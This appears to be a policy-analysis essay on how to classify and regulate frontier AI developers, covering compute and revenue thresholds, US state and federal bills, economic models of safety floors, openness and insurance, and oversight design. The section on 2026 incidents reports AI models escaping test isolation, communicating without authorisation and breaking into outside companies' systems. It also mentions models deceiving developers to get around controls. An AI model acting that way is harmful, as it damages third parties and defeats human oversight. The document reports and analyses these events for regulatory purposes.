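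SB 53 partly accounts for deceptive models. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A developer must report such an incident even if the model has passed every evaluation. But the state learns of the misclassification only after it has happened, and only if the developer notices the deception.

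### Developers behind the frontier

California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also acknowledged in SB 53's findings that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Whether such companies should have lighter duties depends on how far behind they are and what happens before they catch up.

The question is most pressing for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose the best of them trail the leading models by nine months. A leading model acquires a dangerous capability in January, and its developer, under a strict duty, keeps that capability from most users. In October, a developer under a light duty releases an open-weight model with the same capability, so the strict duty has delayed wide access by nine months.

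That may be enough if the danger is that the model finds flaws in widely used software, and the software's makers can repair most of them in six months. It is not enough if the danger is a new pathogen and building the capacity to make vaccines takes three years. Then the open-weight model in October does as much harm as an unrestricted leading model would have in January, and a light duty for followers undoes much of what the strict duty on leaders achieved.

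Followers' lag behind leading developers justifies lighter duties only if it is longer than the time society needs to adapt. If the lag is shorter, followers are so similar to leaders that there is little reason to treat them differently. This comparison has to be made separately for each hazard, which a single compute or revenue threshold can't do.

Revenue is most misleading for open-weight developers, because a developer that gives its model away may have very little revenue but many users. It also can't withdraw the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Monitoring the model after release therefore loses most of its usual advantage, and the duties that apply before release matter more.

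The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this. Its definition of a substantial modification includes releasing a model's weights, if the release makes a new risk assessment necessary. A developer that first offers a model through its own service and later publishes the weights would then have to issue a new transparency report. But the rule applies only above 10²⁶ operations, which a distilled or efficiently trained model may never reach.

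### Sorting developers, models or leaders

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would mainly regulate developers, identified by their spending on research and development or on compute. Their best evidence is o1-mini, the small reasoning model that a compute-based definition probably missed. New training methods can quickly upset the link between a model's compute and its capabilities, but they are less likely to make a company that spends billions on frontier research harmless. Duties that cover several models at once, such as protecting their weights, also fall naturally on the developer.

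A spending threshold misses a cheap but dangerous model, whereas a compute threshold is at least based on the model itself. A large budget also doesn't show what a company is building, since most of a billion dollars could go on many small models that recommend films.

Defenders of compute thresholds usually propose them as a first filter to decide which models to test. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $2 million per model. Testing every model would cost $2 billion. If only 40 models are above the threshold, including nine of the dangerous ones, testing those would cost $80 million. Testing the other 960 would cost $1.92 billion and find one more dangerous model, which is worthwhile only if the expected harm from that model exceeds $1.92 billion.

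Efficiency gains weaken the argument but don't refute it. If five of the ten dangerous models fall below the line, testing every model below it costs $384 million for each additional dangerous model found. The regulator can then lower the line or add a second filter, such as the number of users. Compute is also useful because a developer knows how much it plans to use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

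Defining frontier models by their performance relative to the best models would avoid the problem of efficiency, because a model that matched the best ones would be covered however little compute it had used. The number of models covered would also stay fairly stable as the field advanced. The EU already defines "high-impact capabilities" this way, and uses compute only to presume that a model has them.

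Under a purely relative definition, however, a model that could help make a weapon would drop out of the category once better models appeared, even if society had no new defences and the model was still as dangerous. A developer would also need to know how its model compared with its rivals' models, including unreleased ones. Relative performance seems useful for finding models that nobody has examined, but much less useful for deciding when to lift a duty that addresses a known danger.

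Legislators have combined the approaches. The FRONTIER Act uses a model's compute to decide whether a developer is in scope and the developer's spending to set its tier. California uses compute and revenue, but many of its heavier duties govern how the company runs itself, such as the rules on internal governance and on securing unreleased weights. The combination is sensible as long as the initial compute test is broad, because a developer whose models stay below 10²⁶ operations never faces the later tests, whatever it spends.

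### Registration, reports and audits

Registration gives the regulator a list of developers at little cost and makes it easier to punish one that hides. The federal bill would require large developers to register, and Rep. Trahan's office puts the maximum penalty for violating this and related duties at $1 million per violation per day. In Illinois, large developers must file disclosure statements and pay proportional fees that cover the cost of running the system, according to the Daily Herald.

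These registers will mostly list companies that everyone already knows. Developers with a capable model and low revenue are hard to find, and neither the federal bill's registration duty nor Illinois's disclosure statements, as described, cover them. Requiring a one-page registration from every developer above the compute line would give the regulator much more information at very little cost to each company.

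Incident reports help a regulator find out which classifications were wrong. California requires frontier developers to report incidents involving their frontier models but only encourages them to report incidents involving their other models. Developers with no frontier model have no duty to report. The state will therefore collect evidence about models above 10²⁶ operations but very little about those below, so its reporting system is unlikely to show that the threshold is too high, if it is.

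Employees can supply some of the missing information, since they often know things the developer would prefer to keep quiet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, give the reporting employee monthly updates and send their officers and directors quarterly summaries.

The word "audit" covers two different checks. In Illinois, an independent third party will examine each year whether a large developer has complied with the law, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The FRONTIER Act would also require an annual audit, which would check whether a large developer follows its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass such an audit. The audit makes the developer classify its models more honestly,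 but the developer still does the classifying.

For very large developers, the bill adds a licensed "independent verification organisation", a term that also appears in California's voluntary SB 813. This organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's framework and precautions are good enough. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard rightly compares benefits with harm, but it doesn't set the kind of acceptable failure rate that Levy and Perl want, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model.

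A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives it a reason to look for inadequate precautions. It has less reason to avoid flagging adequate ones by mistake, apart from wanting to keep its client.

Developers would pay for these checks. Anthropic's draft would also let companies pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That condition would stop developers from paying extra for a favorable result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Illinois will screen auditors for conflicts of interest, and the federal bill would prohibit a compliance auditor and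 a developer from holding a financial interest in each other.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports audits for all frontier developers, which would be a uniform duty for everyone above the compute line. This duty would cover the research laboratory in the earlier table. Any small company above the line would also have to bear the fixed cost of an audit, though a company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations is seldom very small.

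### Who can change the categories

The European Commission can amend the compute threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and member states can block, and it can designate individual models in the meantime. Only the legislature can change California's categories, but SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must prefer simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply.

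These criteria favour compute over capability because nobody can establish a model's capability before it is trained. Revenue also does well on verification, since accountants already check it. But the department must also recommend a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If it follows that instruction closely, the threshold will rise as the leading developers advance, and older models will no longer be covered, however dangerous they remain.

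New York's amended law gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In Illinois, the relevant agency can recommend updates to the state's act. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the agency must also list federal rules at least as strict as the state's, so that the state can treat compliance with those rules as compliance with its own.

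The FRONTIER Act has the better criterion for setting thresholds, because it is based on danger rather than rank, but it grants a worse power to change them. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover only the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But the official could only raise the thresholds. The official would also have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold because dangerous capabilities will need less compute.

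The bill's emergency power, as Rep. Trahan's office describes it, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer is in the lowest tier. A provisional order would last 45 days. Anthropic's draft would instead require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt the model, which would better protect developers from false alarms but delay the response to a real one. The bill's power does not extend to models below 10²⁶ operations, so unlike the EU's power of designation, it could not reach a small model.

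Congress may change this. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was still not out when the article appeared ten days later. The July version would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. If the new version passes with the same tiers, a developer will have to classify itself twice, by last year's revenue under state law and by three years of revenue and spending under federal law.

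The industry's argument for a single national standard applies more strongly to this kind of duplication than to the current state laws, which use nearly the same categories. The argument against it is that states can respond to new risks sooner. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose bill failed, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a compute threshold that was right when the freeze began would be eight times too high when it ended.

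## What the models imply for frontier AI developers

The frontier AI laws place most duties on the companies that train very large models. But many people use those models through products that other companies build on them, such as software that summarises a doctor's notes. A regulator therefore has to decide how to divide duties between the two kinds of company. Researchers have recently modelled this choice, and have also studied how rules affect open release and whether developers should have to buy insurance.

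### A safety floor for the downstream firm

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's model for one field. The developer first chooses how safe and how capable to make the model. The specialist can then add to both but can't reduce either. Customers pay more for a safer or more capable product, and the two firms share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either firm or both.

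The following numbers are scaled up from one of the paper's examples. Each unit of safety brings in 4 in revenue, of which each company gets 2, and a company that contributes *x* units of safety pays *x*². Without regulation, each company contributes 1 unit, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its share of the extra revenue. The product has 2 units of safety, and each company receives 4, spends 1 and makes a profit of 3. Performance works the same way and earns each company another 3.

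Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 1.8 units of safety, slightly less than the 2 it already has. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.8 even if it starts from zero. If the developer contributes nothing, it still receives 3.6, which is more than its previous profit of 3. It therefore leaves all the safety work to the specialist, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8. The specialist spends 3.24 and is left with 0.36, but it stays in the market because it still makes money from performance.

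Without the floor, the developer couldn't do this profitably. The specialist would still contribute only 1 unit, so the developer would receive 2.

| Safety floor | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Safety of the product | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
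| 2.4 for the specialist | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | −0.96 |
| 2 for the developer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 for the developer and 4 for the specialist | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A floor that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe if it is set anywhere between 1.5 and 2. A floor between 2 and 3 makes the product safer, but the specialist bears the entire cost. If the floor were above 3, the specialist would leave the market unless the developer contributed more.

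With the floors in the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They could not achieve this by promising each other to contribute 2 units, because without regulation the promises would not be credible. Once the developer had contributed 2 units, the specialist would earn 5 by contributing 1 unit but only 4 by keeping its promise. The developer would expect this and contribute less itself.

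Covering both companies is not enough if the floors are too low. With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1.8 for the specialist, the developer contributes only 0.5 and the product again ends up at 1.8.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general form, some weak floor for the specialist reduces safety whenever both companies would otherwise invest in both safety and performance. The result does not depend on a fixed revenue split, and some floors still reduced safety in simulations where the companies negotiated the split after learning of the regulation.

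The model assumes that customers pay for safety. That is plausible for software that might get a patient's notes wrong, but less so for an AI system that might help someone attack strangers. If neither company would invest in preventing such attacks without regulation, a weak floor can't displace any existing effort, and strict duties on both companies are less likely to make them richer.

The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer points out that a downstream company can't easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the base model. He adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. For frontier AI, the model supports putting substantial duties on the developer even when another company sells the final product, but regulators can't use it to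 determine how strict those duties should be.

### Exemptions for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, so a developer can reduce its duties by releasing a model more openly. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) puts openness on a scale from 0, for an unreleased model, to 1, for one with every component public and no restrictions on use. The regulator sets a threshold *θ*, and a developer whose model is less open than this pays a penalty *P*, which represents the cost of the duties that developers of open models avoid. A specialist can then improve the model, at a lower cost if the model is more open.

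Opening a model reduces the developer's income from subscriptions and licences and requires more documentation, but it improves the developer's reputation and saves hosting costs. In the model, the developer opens up to the threshold only if the penalty is at least

*P* = *θ*[(*δ* − *ε* − *c*)*α*₁ + *α*₀]

Here *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, and *α*₀ and *α*₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist improves it. For each unit of performance, *ε* is the reputational benefit of openness and *c* is the cost of hosting.

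Suppose *δ* is 0.5, *ε* is 0.1, *c* is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.2, and ignore the specialist's improvements. The penalty needed to get a developer to open its model is then about 0.28 for a model with a performance of 1 and 1.39 for one with a performance of 5. With a uniform penalty of 0.5, the developer of the weaker model would open it, but the developer of the stronger one would keep it closed and pay. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty to features such as a model's performance, which would make it type-specific.

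If the penalty is too low for the threshold, regulation costs the companies money without making the model more open. A high enough penalty can benefit both companies when the model is weak, because the specialist improves it a great deal once it is open. If the model is stronger, openness helps the specialist at the developer's expense. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer may withdraw the model.

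The analysis assumes that openness and performance are generally beneficial, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a real regulator must also consider safety risks. An exemption that encourages openness could also lead a developer to publish a dangerous model, which it could never recall. The formula helps a regulator judge how strongly an exemption encourages openness, but the regulator has to decide separately whether it wants that openness.

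### Insurance for the largest risks

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance makes an industry safer. An insured company bears less of the harm it causes, so it may take less care. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses, such as inspections and conditions on cover, more than offset this. Trout presents his framework in words and doesn't solve a formal model. He works for an AI insurance company, although he says it didn't fund the research.

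Trout compares two ways of making insurance compulsory. One, a broad and shallow mandate, would require many developers and downstream firms to buy about $100 million of cover against a wide range of harms, with many exclusions. He expects insurers to compete for customers and wait for claims before studying the risk closely. Insurers would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest AI companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so no independent insurer would check their precautions.

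Trout prefers a narrow and deep insurance mandate that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover against specified catastrophic risks, from a financially strong insurer that isn't a pure captive. His main reason is that developers' incentives are most distorted for catastrophes. They may be unable to pay for the damage, they are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would have to assess the risk before the first claim, and with only a few customers it could afford to examine each one.

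Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide so much cover. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make insurance companies pool the risk if the developers don't. Either arrangement would probably produce a single insurer, which would benefit from its safety research without rivals copying it. Trout points to American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

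Critics doubt that an insurer could price the risk of a particular AI company when the technology is so new. Trout accepts that this would be difficult but replies that a government agency would have the same problem. Insurers could refuse cover to a company without certain protections, and even crude premiums based on the scale of its operations would discourage it from expanding too fast. Critics also worry that insurers would lobby to limit liability, but Trout cites a study of American reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found little evidence of such influence.

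He gives more weight to the objection that private oversight could stop governments from developing their own expertise. He argues that private oversight and government expertise can support each other, since insurers have sometimes lobbied governments to require safety technology such as airbags, but he says the question needs a separate paper.

The policy limit also restricts how well insurance can distinguish between developers, just as firms' limited assets did under liability. With a limit of $2 billion, an insurer has no reason to charge more for a developer that might cause $100 billion of harm than for one that is equally likely to cause $2 billion. Trout argues that a high limit would barely weaken incentives because, beyond some point, larger damages probably don't make companies more careful. Even if he is right, one could not tell from their premiums which developer was more dangerous.

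### Few developers and very large stakes

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, which is few enough to examine individually. If a thorough examination cost $20 million per developer per year, examining ten would cost $200 million a year. That would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. The dollar figures are invented, but the cost of classifying firms seems unlikely to be the main obstacle.

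But when there are few developers, each has more influence over a shared duty. In the earlier example of the ratchet effect, a low-cost firm that shared a duty with 19 others was willing to install a machine that saved it 0.5 a year but revealed its costs. With six firms, half of them low-cost, it would still install the machine, because hiding its costs would save it only 0.39 a year. With four firms, hiding its costs would save it 0.52, so it would not install the machine.

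Similarly, in the lobbying example, twenty firms that shared a duty lightened it only a twentieth as much as each could have lightened a duty of its own, but five firms would lighten it a fifth as much. These results come from simple models, and nobody knows how many developers a shared duty would need to protect the regulator in practice. It is reasonable to infer that one duty for all frontier developers would protect the regulator less than a uniform duty in an ordinary industry, but more than terms negotiated separately with each company.

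The scale of possible harm favours strict duties for every developer within the law's scope. If a missed case does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, the *C*/(*C* + *M*) test allows a light duty only for a developer whose chance of being dangerous is below about 1 per cent. Few tests of a developer could establish that its chance is that low.

But a false alarm can also delay a useful model, and people lose its benefits in the meantime. If that loss made a false alarm as harmful as a missed case, the limit would rise to 50 per cent. The argument for strictness is therefore strongest for duties that don't delay harmless models for long, such as keeping records, protecting model weights and reporting incidents. It is weaker for a duty to stop development, which needs better evidence about the particular model.

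### What developers knew in 2026

A menu of duties works only if developers know their own types. Several incidents in 2026 show that a developer may not know what its models have already done.

In July, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised communication between agents, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant that activity was.

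Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced the connection on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI therefore had relevant evidence roughly eight weeks before it understood what had happened.

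OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start reviewing its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest to April, so Anthropic had been unaware of it for about three months.

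The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were part of these incidents. Someone reading 3,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 12 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. But once Anthropic searched all of its records for this problem, it found the incidents quickly. In these cases, a developer lacked information it could have obtained from its own files.

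The incidents are much weaker evidence about which developers are dangerous. Anthropic's three incidents occurred in tests run with Irregular, an Israeli security company. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular described breaches involving models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue and said it had told all four companies in late July. The companies disclosed the breaches separately, and Google was last.

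In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive says that his company set up the isolation controls incorrectly and that the models did not subvert the safeguards. He has an interest in calling this a simple mistake, and the models still entered other people's systems. But if his account is right, the four disclosures stem from one testing firm's error, so they are not four independent measures of the developers' precautions. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence about OpenAI's own controls, because the models circumvented them on OpenAI's infrastructure.

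All these models were also being tested, often with weaker safeguards than the public versions. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes a later Anthropic filing about four models that reached real systems, perhaps including some from the earlier disclosures. Anthropic said in the filing that it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. The incidents show that containment failed and that models can act harmfully when it does, but not how often the same models would do so in ordinary use or how likely any developer is to cause a catastrophe.

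A regulator also should not judge developers only by how many incidents they report, because a developer that searches 141,006 runs and finds six problems would look worse than one that searches none and reports none. If reporting incidents led to heavier duties, developers would have a reason not to search, the same one Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to search its records, and by setting a larger penalty for not searching than for the incidents themselves.

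A menu can fail when developers are unsure of their own types. In the earlier example with a penalty of 100, safe firms chose the light track and risky firms chose the strict one, which cost 10. Suppose a risky developer thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that it is risky. It then sees a 4.8 per cent chance that the audit will catch it, so it expects the light track to cost 6.8 and chooses it. A penalty above about 167 would deter it from doing so, but would also deter a safe developer with the same belief. The regulator would learn what developers believe about their types, and those beliefs may be wrong.

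### Types that change with each model

A developer's type can change when it trains a new model, changes its safeguards or lets several models work together. In the earlier example of a test with 90 per cent accuracy, sorting was worth 2.72 per firm before testing costs. Suppose that halfway through the year firms' types change so much that the old labels carry no information about them, but the regulator keeps the same duties. Sorting then loses as much in the second half of the year as it gained in the first, so its value over the year is zero. If the regulator instead returns every firm to the uniform duty halfway through the year, it keeps the first half's gain of 1.36 per firm.

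Real developers don't change so completely, since much of their staff, equipment and security stays the same. But the example suggests that a classification should expire when a developer starts training a substantially different model, and that the developer should then return to a default duty until someone reassesses it. When the possible harm is catastrophic, the default should probably be strict.

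The regulator also can't wait until release to make this assessment. OpenAI says an internal research model it did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. A classification based only on public products would have missed that model, and a staged release would not have applied to it.

### Three designs compared

A regulator could apply one duty to all frontier developers, set a common minimum and add duties by type, or supervise each developer under individual terms. The table compares these designs on the points above.

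| Point | One duty for all | Common minimum with added duties | Individual supervision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Gives some protection against lobbying and hidden costs | Gives that protection for the minimum only | Gives little protection, because each developer's own conduct affects its terms | Models of lobbying and the ratchet effect |
| Catastrophic harm | Misses no developer in scope if the duty is strict | Limits the damage from a wrong classification if the minimum is strict | Depends on the supervisor recognising danger | *C*/(*C* + *M*) test, plus inference |
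| Changing types | Needs no reclassification | Can return developers to a default duty between assessments | Can adapt fastest if the supervisor sees internal models | Example of expired labels, plus inference |
| Developers that don't know their type | Can require every developer to search its records | Can put the search in the minimum | Lets the supervisor search as well | Inference from the 2026 incidents |

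The case for a uniform duty is stronger if the law's scope already excludes some developers. If the law covers only ten companies and all are about equally dangerous, classifying them further gains little. But the covered developers may differ greatly, and when the risks are catastrophic, even one exceptionally dangerous developer can matter. A uniform duty strict enough for that developer might unnecessarily delay useful models from the other nine.

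A common set of minimum duties handles uncertainty about developers' types better than type-specific duties alone, because it applies even if the regulator misclassifies a developer. It could require every developer above a broad threshold to search its test records, report serious incidents, protect its weights and include internal models in its risk assessments. The regulator could then add outside testing or deployment limits for the models that seem most dangerous. Common duties would also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. In its filing, Anthropic warned that pausing training could leave it behind its rivals, a risk that is smaller if they have the same duties.

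Laufer and colleagues' result suggests that the minimum should not fall mainly on downstream firms, though it does not show which of the three designs a regulator should choose. The developer and the firm that sells the product may need different duties, and both sets must be demanding enough that neither company can leave the work to the other.

The investigation that followed the Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what individual supervision involves. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They produced a 91-page analysis, so a small team can learn a good deal if a developer lets it in.

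But the developer set the limits of the investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning in late May. According to The Decoder, METR argues that a thorough independent investigation needs much wider access, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search training data. A supervisor therefore needs the legal power to decide what to examine, as well as staff who can understand the evidence.

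Supervisors can also make the same mistake about every developer. Suppose each of four developers has a 10 per cent chance of being evaluated badly. The chance that all four are evaluated badly is 1 in 10,000 if they use separate evaluators whose mistakes are independent, but 1 in 10 if they share one evaluator that makes the same mistake for everyone. A regulator that relies on individual supervision should therefore avoid sending every developer to the same evaluator, even if that evaluator is the best available.

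On balance, the best of the three designs seems to be a common minimum with added duties, including individual supervision for the few developers that could do the most harm. This is an inference, since none of the models compares the three designs directly. In the earlier two-type example, even perfect knowledge of firms' types would add only 2.40 per firm to what a 90 per cent accurate test achieves. The benefit of closer supervision for frontier AI depends on how much the developers differ, which the 2026 incidents do not show.
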